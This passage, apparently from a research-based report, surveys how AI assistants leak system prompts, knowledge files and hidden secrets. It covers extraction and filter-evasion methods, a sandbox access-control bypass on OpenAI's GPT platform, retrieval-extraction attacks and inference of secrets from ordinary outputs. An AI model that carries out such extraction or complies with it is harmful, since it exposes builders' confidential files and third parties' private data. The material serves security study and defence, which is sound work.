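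The same difficulty affects the public collections of leaked prompts. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 88 prompts from six GitHub collections to judge commercial products, and reported that roughly 40 per cent of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. That finding depends on the prompts being accurate, so they asked the collectors how they checked them. The collectors said they repeated extractions in separate chats and looked for a text that was consistent and plausible for the product, which is Zhang and colleagues' method done by eye.

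Lin and colleagues also checked the prompts by looking for each product in the other five collections. They found a counterpart for 50 of the 88 prompts. For 22 of these, the two texts overlapped by more than 70 per cent, including eight that overlapped by at least 99 per cent. The other 38 prompts appeared in only one collection, so readers have only the collectors' word that they are authentic.

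Low overlap doesn't mean that a text is false. Overlap is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both texts. One collection's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 ran to 102,000 characters and another's to 237,000, because the second included tool descriptions. Even if the longer text contained every character of the shorter, the overlap could not exceed about 60 per cent. Invented texts can also have high overlap, because maintainers of separate collections can copy from each other, and two people who extract from the same model can receive the same invention. Lin and colleagues nevertheless take high overlap as confirmation that nobody fabricated the prompts.

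### Checking a prompt by its effects

A tester who has a candidate prompt, such as an extraction or the owner's original, can also check whether the assistant behaves as if it had that prompt. This is called prompt membership inference, and it requires a candidate because it doesn't recover any text. Larkfield could use this method if it suspected another company of running a copy of its adviser.

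Levin and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, Prompt Detective, in 2025. As *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes it, the tester asks a model the same questions under two system prompts and collects several answers to each. In Larkfield's case, one set of answers would come from the suspected copy and the other from Larkfield's own prompt. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each prompt, and measures how similar the two averages are.

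Answers vary even under a single prompt, so the tester needs to know how much difference to expect by chance. To estimate this, the software pools the answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the similarity again, repeating the process many times. If the two prompts are the same, the original groups should be about as similar as the random ones. If only one random split in a thousand produces groups as dissimilar as the original ones, the prompts are very probably different.

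The test is better at showing that two prompts differ than that they are the same. Suppose the copy has every line of Larkfield's prompt except the rule about the hardship fund. Fifty questions about pensions would probably reveal no difference, because the missing rule would never come into play. The employee has the same problem if she wants to confirm her extraction. She can test a line she has seen by asking questions it should affect, such as a general question about help with debt followed by one that names the hardship fund, but she can't use this method to look for a line her extraction left out.

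A difference may also have nothing to do with the prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a related test for whether a provider is running the model it advertises, designed to detect any observable change, including further training, compression, inserted instructions or a different model. Larkfield would therefore have to run its own prompt on the model that the suspected copy uses. It might be able to identify that model, since Zhang and colleagues did so for 71.7 per cent of 60 test services by running their extracted prompt on six candidate models and choosing the one whose answers were most similar.

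*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of this idea, using 288,000 responses from four families of models. The choice of system prompt accounted for 24.4 per cent of the variation in the output. When the suspected copy ran on the same model as the original, the paper's method scored a real copy higher than an unrelated assistant 87.6 per cent of the time. It also worked well on paraphrased prompts. But on a task with short, structured answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the figure from 97.8 to 54.7 per cent, which is close to guessing. A company that copied Larkfield's prompt could add such a sentence without knowing that the test existed.

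### Planting a secret

Researchers who build the assistant themselves can avoid most of these difficulties by planting a known string, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did with their 16-character code. If the model makes up a different string, the test correctly records no disclosure, even if the reply looks convincing.

In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) tested assistants with tools by planting a secret key in their data. They gave ten agents access to simulated email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage, which held 64 everyday entries and one containing the key. The system prompt told the agent to keep confidential information to itself. Because a model's behaviour can depend on the wording of this instruction, they wrote 20 system prompts by hand and had a model expand them into 2,000 variations.

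In these tests, the attacker planted text in one of the tools, for example by sending the user an email. The user then asked an ordinary question, the agent read the planted text, and the researchers checked whether the key appeared in the agent's output. The agent had a single tool in four of the 20 combinations tested and all four tools in the other 16, where the researchers varied which tool held the key and which held the attacker's text. They made 100 attempts on each combination, spread over 14 techniques, and excluded the roughly one in ten that failed because of a technical error.

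Every agent disclosed the key in response to at least one technique. Because Evertz and colleagues could tell for certain whether each attempt had extracted the key, they could also change one part of the set-up and measure the effect. They put the key in the system prompt of two Llama 3.1 models that had no tools, and the models disclosed it in 14.6 and 22.4 per cent of attacks. When they moved it into a single tool that the model could read, the rates rose to 20.3 and 63.0 per cent. Neither model disclosed the key when asked 100 harmless questions, such as whether it liked pineapple on pizza, which ties the disclosures to the attacks and rules out a model that reveals the key at random.

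Exact matching can also catch a disclosure that someone skimming for tone would mistake for a refusal. In Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' audit, one model refused a request at length, listed what it would not do, and then quoted the code in full while assuring the user that it would remain protected.

An exact search for the 16-character key misses a key that the model spells backwards, encodes or prints with a symbol between the characters, unless the tester undoes the change first. It also detects nothing except the key. When Zoppi Serpa and colleagues presented their request as an audit, GPT-5-nano refused to reproduce its instructions, then offered lines for a policy, one of which forbade disclosing internal prompts. The search records no disclosure here. Those lines may be a paraphrase of the real prompt or a stock policy, and the search can't determine which.

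Evertz and colleagues present their planted key as a conservative lower bound, reasoning that a system unable to protect one fixed string is unlikely to protect anything subtler. But an adviser that never prints a planted code might still explain the hardship-fund rule in its own words, because a rule, unlike a random code, has a meaning that can be paraphrased. Larkfield could catch some paraphrased disclosures by planting a detail that survives rewording, such as an invented insurer with an odd premium in a test copy of the consultancy's comparison. Someone has to judge whether looser paraphrases reveal the meaning, and testers usually use another model for this, which also makes mistakes.

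### What fifty conversations can show

A tester who can judge each reply with certainty must still decide how many replies to collect. A model's output is partly random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time.

Suppose that the adviser has a 2 per cent chance of disclosing its password in any one conversation with a determined employee. The chance that it keeps the password in one conversation is 0.98, and the chance that it does so in 50 independent conversations is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

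1 − 0.98^50 = 1 − 0.364 = 0.636

An employee who tries 50 times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting the password at least once, and a single success is enough to expose it.

The same sum is bad news for Larkfield's own tests. If it runs 50 trial conversations before launch, it has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no disclosure at all from an adviser with this fault. To find out what a clean result does establish, Larkfield can look for the highest disclosure rate p that would still produce 50 clean conversations 5 per cent of the time:

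(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

If 50 conversations produce no disclosures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the disclosure rate is about 5.8 per cent. (This bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval would be 7.1 per cent.) At that rate, 1,000 conversations of the same kind would produce about 58 disclosures. Dividing three by the number of conversations without a disclosure gives a quick approximation of the bound, which here is 6 per cent. Larkfield would need 299 such conversations to bring the bound below 1 per cent, and nearly 3,000 to bring it below 0.1 per cent. Even Evertz and colleagues' result of no disclosures in 100 harmless questions is consistent with an accidental disclosure rate of up to 3 per cent for each model.

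Both calculations assume that the conversations are independent, but repeated tests often aren't. Evertz and colleagues set their models to the lowest available randomness so that others could reproduce the results. At that setting, sending the same input 50 times would produce nearly the same reply each time, and the tester would learn little more than from sending it once. In the tests without tools, Evertz and colleagues drew a different system prompt and a new key for each attempt, which restores some variety. Messages within one conversation aren't independent either, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input.

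Averages over techniques can also be misleading. In their single-tool tests, Evertz and colleagues tried each of the 14 techniques eight times per tool. By the same calculation, a technique that failed all eight times could still have a true success rate as high as 31 per cent. If one technique always worked and the other 13 never did, the average would be 7 per cent, but an attacker who knew which one to use would succeed every time.

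The 64 per cent and 5.8 per cent figures do not cover techniques the tester did not try. They apply only if future conversations come from the same pool as the past ones, and someone looking for a weakness will deliberately go outside that pool. In Agarwal and colleagues' two-message tests of GPT-4, the first message alone worked 1.6 per cent of the time. A tester who sent only that message in 50 independent conversations would have had a 45 per cent chance of seeing no disclosure. She could then have correctly reported an upper bound of 5.8 per cent, even though asking again almost always produced a disclosure.

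Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any reply containing five consecutive words or symbols from the prompt. Their original requests had worked on most prompts, but with the filter their success rate fell to zero on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and one of the Vicuna models. They then wrote new requests, and most of their successes came from asking the model to put a symbol between the words. The new requests recovered 72 per cent of the prompts from the largest Llama 2 model despite the filter.

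## How do uploaded documents get out?

After Larkfield uploads the benefits handbook and the insurers' comparison, OpenAI's platform stores the files, searches them, copies them into the code sandbox and exchanges messages about them with the employee's browser. This is ordinary web software, and a bug in it can give the employee a file without going through the model. She can also try to get the model to repeat the passages that retrieval gives it.

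Larkfield's confidentiality instruction is in the system prompt, so it can only help prevent leaks through the model's answers. It can't stop a server from sending too much data to a browser.

### What the browser receives

*When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traced knowledge files across OpenAI's platform. It examined the listing that the GPT store sends when someone searches it, the messages that pass between server and browser during a conversation, and the visible reply. The listings, collected on 17 July 2024, covered 651,022 GPTs, of which 154,870 (23.79 per cent) had knowledge files, with an average of four each.

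Collecting conversations with every GPT would have taken four to six years because of ChatGPT's usage limits, so the researchers chose the 1,000 most used and 500 at random. They reached 1,466 of these and recorded 11,820 messages. In all, they found five ways an outsider with only a registered account could learn about the uploaded files.

| Route | What a user could obtain |
|---|---|
| Store listing (metadata) | Number and types of files, and their identifiers |
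| Start-up messages | Titles, types, sizes and identifiers |
| Retrieval messages | Titles and, for 55.3 per cent of files, the content |
| Code sandbox | The original files |
| Asking the model | Titles and content, possibly incomplete or invented |

The first three routes have the same cause, which security specialists call excessive data exposure. The server sends more data than the page needs and relies on the browser not to display the rest. The employee never sees the extra data on her screen, but her computer has received it.

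A file's title or size is often harmless, though a title such as "Redundancy plan" would not be. The retrieval messages are more serious because, when a GPT searched its files, they gave the browser the full text of each file the search tool opened, even if the answer needed only one paragraph. The tool seemed to take the smallest file first and stop once the total passed roughly 100,000 tokens. OpenAI hasn't published how this works, so Shen and colleagues inferred the order from the messages.

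Suppose Larkfield's handbook is 30,000 tokens long and the insurers' comparison is 60,000. Together they fall below the threshold, so an employee who asked about her leave could have received the whole comparison in the background. If the comparison were 90,000 tokens, the total would exceed the threshold, and she would probably have received only the handbook, which she already has. Consistent with this explanation, the route exposed 89 per cent of Word documents and 79 per cent of plain text files, but only 51 per cent of PDFs, which are often longer.

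Other platforms handle files differently. Shen and colleagues built test assistants on Poe and found that a "sources" window openly showed users the files' titles and content. On FlowGPT, another platform for sharing assistants, they found no exposure in the listings, messages or replies. That test was much smaller, but it suggests that an assistant can search documents without exposing them in the background.

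### The code sandbox

When Larkfield ticked the box for running Python code, this also put a copy of every knowledge file in the adviser's sandbox so that programs could open them. The platform let only the builder download these copies, and an ordinary user who clicked a download link got an error.

Shen and colleagues found a way around the rule. This kind of fault is called broken access control, in which a system has a rule about who may do what but does not enforce it in every case. Here the model could read everything in the sandbox and took requests from the user, so a user with no right to a file could use the model's access to it.

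Shen and colleagues tested 450 randomly chosen GPTs that had knowledge files. The code tool was on in 296 of them, and the researchers downloaded original files from 284 of those, or 95.95 per cent. They got 1,177 of the 1,266 files in this group. They got none of the 587 files from the 154 GPTs without the tool. This is probably not due to chance, because without the tool there is no sandbox to hold copies of the files. The store listings showed 83,208 GPTs with both files and the code tool, so the researchers estimated that about 79,800 were exposed.

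Of the 12 failures, six came from a technical error that stopped the GPT from producing any download links. In the other six, the builder had told the GPT not to disclose its files, and it refused. Shen and colleagues could still read content from those six GPTs' files in the retrieval messages. They tested defensive wording separately, with mixed results.

A different fault let files cross from one assistant to another. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on a security blog, showed that OpenAI gave each user one sandbox, shared by all the GPTs that user opened. If Larkfield's employee consulted the adviser and then a GPT built by a thief, the thief's GPT could read or overwrite any files left from the first conversation, including knowledge files and anything she had uploaded. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) described the same problem and noted that a badly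 made GPT could give away the files of another GPT in the same sandbox, however carefully the other GPT's builder had written its instructions.

### A flaw or a design choice?

Marco Figueroa, who manages generative-AI bug-bounty programmes at Mozilla, came across the sandbox by accident when he asked ChatGPT to tidy up some Python code and got an error about a missing directory, according to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*. He then listed the sandbox's files, uploaded new ones, moved them around and ran them. He called this a "pure design flaw" and warned that such detailed information might one day help someone break out of the sandbox.

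OpenAI told Dark Reading that it did not consider any of this a vulnerability or unexpected behaviour, and that his research contained technical inaccuracies. On the builders' files, it pointed to its documentation, which advised them not to include information they did not want users to know. It also cited a warning on the configuration page: "Files can be downloaded when Code Interpreter is enabled." (Code Interpreter is OpenAI's name for the code tool.)

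OpenAI introduced GPTs on 6 November 2023, and the warning was in place by 14 November, when an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported the same wording. At the end of that year, *Opening A Pandora's Box*, by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, listed downloading among the code tool's ordinary functions.

OpenAI's position is strong with respect to its own systems. People who run programs need to see their files, and a sandbox lets them do this without reaching anything outside it. But the builder's files are inside the sandbox too, so it doesn't protect them from the user. Figueroa's more immediate complaint was that organisations had put confidential data into GPTs without realising that others could get at it.

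The access rule that Shen and colleagues found also casts doubt on the claim that everything worked as intended. If OpenAI meant users to download knowledge files, it had no reason to show them an error when the same link worked for the builder. An earlier research team had run into this obstacle, failed to download most of the original files, and blamed unknown problems in ChatGPT's back end. It seems more likely that OpenAI first allowed or tolerated downloads, then tried to restrict them to builders and didn't fully succeed. Its published warning remained true throughout, but a builder who turns on the code tool for calculations has little reason to expect it to affect file access.

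### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI fixed the shared sandbox in May 2024, about six months after Embrace the Red reported the problem. By then it had also begun leaving the code tool off by default in new GPTs. This protects builders who never think about the setting, but not those who, like Larkfield, want the tool.

It is unclear whether users can still download uploaded files. OpenAI acknowledged Shen and colleagues' report, but their paper does not record a fix. An undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT code interpreter doesn't work on non-creator accounts*, suggests a later change. Its author found that the code tool worked for everyone until he attached a knowledge file to his GPT, after which it worked only for him. If OpenAI did this deliberately, it would close the download route by denying other users the sandbox altogether. The author thought it was a bug, and OpenAI had not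 confirmed either explanation.

Another forum post, *Suddenly, my GPT stopped recognizing the file path for knowledge-base files*, describes a document template that disappeared from a GPT's sandbox around 29 January and reappeared a day later. The platform was evidently still copying knowledge files into the sandbox then. But the poster built the GPT, so the post doesn't show what other users could reach.

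There is no public confirmation that OpenAI has closed the other platform routes. Shen and colleagues argued that closing the routes through the store listing, start-up messages and retrieval messages required changes to the platform's interfaces, which builders cannot make. OpenAI's current help page, *Creating and editing GPTs*, explains how to upload files but not whether users can download them.

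OpenAI is winding the product down. According to its help page, people with personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and a forum post, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted that restriction as current on 18 August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced on 26 October that affected Enterprise customers could no longer create them either, except in government-certified workspaces. Existing GPTs keep working until their retirement dates, and OpenAI directs customers to a "Plugin Creator" for new work. Shen and colleagues' percentages therefore describe the platform as it was in 2024. The faults they found could recur in any product that stores a builder's files and lets a model handle them for strangers, but someone would have to test the replacement to know whether it has them.

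### Counting the leaks

A tester who has no access to the background messages can ask a GPT what files it has, but the GPT may list files that don't exist. Shen and colleagues could check such answers because they already had the real titles from the start-up and retrieval messages. The titles obtained by asking had an accuracy of 0.842 for GPTs with the code tool and 0.654 for GPTs without it. Some GPTs named only part of their collection, and others made up files. The tool probably helps because the model can look at the sandbox's contents instead of relying on what appears in its input.

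Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025) built an automated tester called GPTs-Filtor, described in *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*. They took the 1,000 most popular GPTs in each of eight categories and used a third-party directory to pick out the 1,331 with knowledge files. GPTs-Filtor asked each GPT about its files in plain language, then sent an operating-system command, and recorded the network traffic. It found the full text of 3,645 files in the traffic of 618 GPTs. The files included a bank's internal audit records.

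The paper gives its percentages as shares of all 1,331 GPTs. The software tested only 1,142 of them, because 165 were inaccessible and another 24 gave no usable response, so the rates among the tested GPTs are noticeably higher.

| Evidence of a leak | GPTs | Share of 1,331 with files | Share of 1,142 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a plain-language request | 813 | 61.1% | 71.2% |
| Reply to a computer command | 885 | 66.5% | 77.5% |
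| Full file text in network traffic | 618 | 46.4% | 54.1% |

The traffic figure is the most reliable of the three because the software had the text itself. For the replies, the software checked for a refusal or a denial that any files existed, so a reply with neither could count as a leak even if the GPT had invented its list of files.

Yan and colleagues also checked 20 GPTs by hand and noticed that a GPT could list ten files in its reply while only five appeared in the traffic. They attributed this to inconsistent protection. The size threshold that Shen and colleagues found is a simpler explanation, since the platform would have sent only the five smallest files. Alternatively, the GPT may have invented some of the ten.

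Only 4 of the 130 GPTs in the writing category, or 3 per cent, exposed files in traffic, against 32 to 59 per cent in every other category. The low figure looks suspicious because the same gap would appear if most of the 189 GPTs that the software could not test were in this category. Builders of writing assistants may instead be unusually careful, but the paper offers no evidence of that.

Su and colleagues reported a still lower rate, with knowledge files leaking from 412 of 1,000 GPTs, or 41.2 per cent. Their sample favoured GPTs that could run code and handle files, which should raise the rate, but it was not limited to GPTs known to have files, which should lower it. They had no independent record of the real files to compare with the answers. They noticed that the GPTs that resisted shared a setting that prevented users from running code, which agrees with what Shen and colleagues found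 in the sandbox.

These percentages measure different things. When a GPT had files and the code tool, Shen and colleagues could download the originals about 96 per cent of the time. Recording the traffic of popular GPTs with files revealed full text in roughly half of cases. Su and colleagues' figure of 41.2 per cent is hard to apply to any particular assistant, because it counts GPTs that resisted together with GPTs that may have had nothing to leak.

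### What the files contained

Shen and colleagues checked whose material was in 566 of the PDFs they had downloaded. Two of the researchers read each file separately and agreed on 94.7 per cent. They labelled 163 files, or 28.8 per cent, as infringing copyright, 365 as potentially legitimate and 38 as unknown. The infringing files included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, internal filings from a listed company worth about 400 million dollars, and training materials for certification exams that cost more than 2,000 dollars.

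They counted a file as infringing if it contained an explicit notice against copying, and described the result as an approximate lower bound. The count could be too low, because they classed research papers and lecture slides as legitimate, and many of those are under copyright. It could also be too high, because a notice shows who owns a document but not whether the builder had permission to use it. Larkfield's licensed comparison, for example, would presumably carry such a notice.

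### Making the model repeat what it retrieves

Even if a platform has none of these faults, the model still has to read passages from the files to answer questions about them. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, studied how to extract those passages. Each of their queries combined an ordinary question, which determined what passages the retrieval step would fetch, with an instruction to repeat the text the model had been given.

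They began with systems they had built themselves, so that they knew exactly which passages the model had received. The documents were 1,165 Wikipedia articles, 1.57 million words in total, all created after 1 November 2023 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They asked 230 old questions from a public collection, which had no particular connection to the articles. This hardly mattered, because the search returns the closest passages even when none of them is close to the question. An outsider who knows nothing about Larkfield's files can therefore start with almost any question and learn from what comes back.

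Qi and colleagues compared the output with the retrieved text using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, where 100 means a perfect match. Nine of the ten models scored above 70. Scores ranged from 46.1 for SOLAR to 99.2 for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, and the best score in each size class rose with size. Four models scored an average of 66 points higher with instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what people ask, than without it. A model that follows Larkfield's instructions better is also likely to be better at following an employee's instruction to copy out the comparison.

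How a system split its documents into passages also affected how much text leaked. With the same total amount of text in the input, the model reproduced more from a few long passages than from many short ones, and more when each passage ended with a complete sentence. Both choices also make the text more coherent for honest users. When the researchers told another model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, not to repeat anything from its context, the share of text they recovered fell only from 88.9 to 87.6 per cent. Changing how the model handled the order of its input reduced the share to 58 per cent, and combining the two measures reduced it to 52 per cent.

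GPTs refused these simple requests or returned nothing. Qi and colleagues therefore first extracted the GPTs' system prompts, which described the built-in tool for searching uploaded files, and used that description to direct their requests at the tool. In March 2024 they tried this on 25 GPTs in fields such as law, finance, medicine and cyber security. All 25 disclosed text from their files, 17 after one query and the other eight after two. Each query yielded about 750 words on average.

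### How much of a file can repeated queries recover?

A few hundred words from the insurers' comparison would embarrass Larkfield, but a competitor of the consultancy would want the whole document. Qi and colleagues tested how much text they could extract with 100 queries. They tried to extract the first Harry Potter book, which is 77,000 words long, from a public GPT that contained all seven, and their collection of Wikipedia articles from a GPT they had set up themselves. They had each GPT write the questions, and they removed repeated passages before measuring how much they had extracted. They recovered 41.73 per cent of the book and 3.22 per cent of the Wikipedia collection.

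About 50,000 words were extracted from the Wikipedia collection and about 32,000 from the book. The collection was 20 times as long, so this was only 3.22 per cent of its text, compared with 41.73 per cent of the book. The book's figure may also be higher because the model had memorised some of the text in training. In the earlier tests, Llama 2 models scored 9.4 points higher on Harry Potter than on the new articles, which suggests that the books were in their training data.

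A simple model shows why recovery slows down. Suppose that a system has divided its files into N passages, that each query returns k of them, and that every passage is equally likely to come back. The chance that one query misses a particular passage is 1 − k/N. The chance that q independent queries all miss it is that number multiplied by itself q times, so the share of passages that come back at least once is, on average:

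1 − (1 − k/N)^q

If Larkfield's files make up 1,000 passages, each query returns four, and an employee sends 250 queries, the result is:

1 − (1 − 4/1,000)^250 = 1 − 0.996^250 = 0.633

She has received 1,000 passages, as many as the files contain, but many were repeats, so she has only about 63 per cent of the collection. By the same formula, she would need 748 queries to reach 95 per cent and 1,149 to reach 99 per cent. For Qi and colleagues' Harry Potter result, the formula predicts that a second set of 100 queries would have raised recovery from 42 to about 66 per cent.

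The formula counts the passages that retrieval returns to the model. If the model repeats each passage correctly only four times in five, k is effectively 3.2 instead of 4, and coverage after 250 queries falls to 55 per cent.

In practice, some passages come back more often than others, because the search picks those most similar to the question. Employees' questions about pensions will keep bringing back the same few pages. A general introduction may resemble dozens of questions and come back often, unlike a footnote on dental cover in Northern Ireland. Suppose that half of the 1,000 passages come back nine times as often as the other half. After 250 queries the employee would have about 84 per cent of the popular half and 18 per cent of the rest, or 51 per cent overall. This is less than uniform retrieval would give, and most of the missing passages would be specialised material, which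 may be what the consultancy charges for.

An attacker can do better than the formula by choosing questions carefully. With no repeats, 250 queries returning four passages each would cover all 1,000. *RAG-Thief* (2024) describes an agent that works towards this by using each recovered passage to write its next query. Systems often let neighbouring passages overlap slightly, so the end of one passage is a good search term for the next. The agent has a language model guess how the text continues in both directions, then searches for those guesses. A guess only has to resemble the missing passage more than it resembles anything else in the files.

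### Extraction through ordinary questions

An instruction to copy out hidden text is fairly easy to recognise, and so is a reply that contains a long stretch of a known document. *Silent Leaks* (2025) describes an attack that avoids both. The attacker asks natural-looking questions built around words that are likely to matter in the collection, records which words led to useful answers, and gradually moves from those to related words. The assistant answers in its own words, as it would for any other user.

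The attacker gets the information in a document but loses most of its wording. That would be a poor result for a novel, but for the insurers' comparison it might be nearly as good as the original, since a competitor needs the premiums and exclusions more than the consultancy's sentences. Larkfield would also have trouble objecting to any single question. An employee who asks which insurer covers dental treatment is using the adviser as intended. Someone trying to rebuild the comparison asks 250 questions of the same kind, so Larkfield could recognise her only by their number and pattern.

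Answers in the assistant's own words are harder to verify than copied passages, because two paraphrases can differ and both be right. The model may also fill a gap from its training, for example by giving a made-up premium for a competing insurer.

### Testing whether a particular document is there

The consultancy that wrote the comparison already has the text and wants to know whether another company's assistant is using it without a licence. Document membership inference tests for this. Qi and colleagues suggested that a copyright owner could also use their method for this purpose, by sending questions about its work and seeing how much of the work the assistant returns.

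The crudest version, used in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024), gives the assistant a passage and asks whether it is among the assistant's documents. An assistant with a confidentiality instruction may refuse to answer, and the question reveals what the tester is looking for. *Riddle Me This!* (2025) instead used natural questions that the target document answers and that an assistant would struggle with otherwise. The consultancy might ask about an unusual exclusion it found in one insurer's small print.

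Suppose that an assistant with the comparison gets 80 per cent of such questions right, and one without it gets 20 per cent right by luck or general knowledge. The consultancy asks ten questions and treats seven or more correct answers as a sign that the assistant has the document. If the questions are independent, an assistant with the document would reach seven about 88 per cent of the time, and one without it less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Ten ordinary questions can therefore show whether the document is there, which might take hundreds of queries by extraction.

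In practice the consultancy would not know the 20 per cent figure and would have to estimate it, for instance by putting the same questions to the underlying model without any files. This control can't rule out other sources, because the other company may have bought a different report that found the same exclusion, or its staff may have read the insurers' small print. The best questions therefore concern details that could only have come from the consultancy, such as a mistake in one of its tables. Such a detail works like a planted secret, except that the builder's supplier plants it and the builder may not know it is there.

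## What can be inferred when the assistant never quotes a secret?

Even if Larkfield's adviser refused every request for its instructions and files, an employee could still learn something from its ordinary answers, because the model processes the whole system prompt before it answers. The prompt can affect the examples and numbers it chooses and the questions it declines, and somebody who knows what to look for can infer some of the prompt's contents from those effects.

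She might recover the words of the hidden text, the function it performs or a single fact in it, and each loss harms Larkfield in a different way. The words matter most when they belong to someone else, like the licensed comparison of insurers, or when they embarrass the company, like the rule about the hardship fund. A rival who recovers the function can offer the same service without copying a sentence. A single fact, such as a colleague's diagnosis, may be worthless to a rival, but disclosing it harms the colleague, and Larkfield is responsible for that harm.

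In 2024, Collin Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov published output2prompt, an early method for reconstructing the wording of hidden prompts from a model's outputs. Several studies from 2026 look for the influence of hidden text without reconstructing its wording.

### Stories written around a secret word

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) put a secret word in a model's system prompt, told the model not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story of five to eight paragraphs. They used 15 words, including "violin", "lighthouse", "patience" and "invoice". No story contained its secret word. But when the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A model asked to guess the secret word named it on its first attempt.

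The guessing model was usually the same model that had written the story. In one test, it had up to 20 attempts to name the word and succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with Opus 4.6 and 13 of 30 with DeepSeek V3.2, but only one of 30 with GPT-5.4. It received feedback after each wrong guess. An outsider would not have that feedback, but could treat the 20 guesses as a list of candidates.

In the other test, the guesser received two stories with different secret words, was told one of the words, and had to choose the story that went with it. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The highest score was 79.3 per cent, for Llama 4 Maverick. When one story had no secret, the highest score was 80.2 per cent, for Opus 4.6.

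Choosing between two stories is much easier than naming the word, because the guesser is shown the right word. An employee would be in this position if she had heard a rumour about the hardship fund and wanted to know whether the adviser's prompt mentioned it. The 79 per cent figure is a poor guide to her chances if she had no idea what the prompt contained.

Holtzman and West suggest that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it. A story involves many open choices, such as its setting and the hero's job, and the secret can decide a choice that was otherwise close. Larger models were more susceptible. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable influence, but one with 70 billion scored 84 per cent.

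### Why avoiding the subject can also reveal it

The researchers then gave a stronger instruction, telling the model to avoid any theme, image or wording that someone could associate with the secret. Most scores fell well below 50 per cent. A guesser with no information would score about 50 per cent, so a much lower score means the stories still carry information and the guesser is misreading it.

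Suppose one writer is hiding "violin" in its story and another is hiding "cactus". The first avoids music, while the second avoids only deserts and plants, so its story may mention a song. When the researchers ask which story hides "violin", the guesser wrongly picks the one with the song. Anyone who knows about this effect can reverse the guesser's answers, which gives the scores in the last column.

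| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Same, with answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

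Under the stronger instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, regardless of their secrets. But when the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. A reader with all 15 stories could have identified that secret by elimination.

With the stronger instruction, the guesser named the exact word in only 2 of 210 trials across all seven models, down from 45. An attacker is therefore much less likely to discover an unknown secret, but one who already has a guess can still check it. They would need to know to reverse the answers, which they could learn by testing the same model with their own secrets.

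GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly below 50 per cent even with the milder instruction, and Holtzman and West count this as leakage too. The evidence is weaker here because two other models found little to use in GPT-5.4's stories. Opus 4.6 scored 43 per cent when reading them, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 50 per cent.

Whether a secret shows through also depends on the kind of writing. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 scored clearly above chance. Larkfield's adviser mostly gives short factual answers, and its prompt is a page long instead of one word, so a theme is less likely to show through. Holtzman and West expect that a longer prompt might hide a secret among other influences.

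### Reading a number from what the model avoids

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, used random numbers of one, two, four or eight digits as secrets, which are easier to score. They put a number in the system prompt of eight commercial models and told each model to keep it private. All 160 direct requests for a number failed. The researchers then asked for harmless output, such as a list of 20 random two-digit numbers.

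A model that obeys an instruction not to reveal a secret number tends to leave that number out when asked to list numbers. If it otherwise chose evenly among 100 two-digit values, ten lists of 20 numbers would miss any other particular value about 13 per cent of the time (0.99^200 = 0.134). An observer who ruled out every value that appeared would have about 14 candidates left, including the secret. After 50 lists, only the secret would almost certainly remain.

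Real models pick some numbers more often than others, so Fairoze and colleagues trained a second, smaller model, which they call a decoder, to infer the secret number from the replies. An attacker can produce the training examples without access to anyone's assistant by writing prompts with numbers of her own, sending them to the same commercial model and recording the replies. From these, the decoder learns how the replies change with the number. The attacker then collects ordinary replies from the real assistant and has the decoder estimate each digit of the secret number.

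With the best combination of request and decoder, the researchers recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they recovered 82 per cent from Opus 4.6 and 44 per cent from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They got the Opus result by recovering the digits from left to right, each time asking for numbers that began with the digits they already had. GPT-5.4's stories had revealed almost nothing, but the decoder still got 99.5 per cent of the digits right in its two-digit secrets. The researchers never did better than chance with GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast on secrets of four or more digits.

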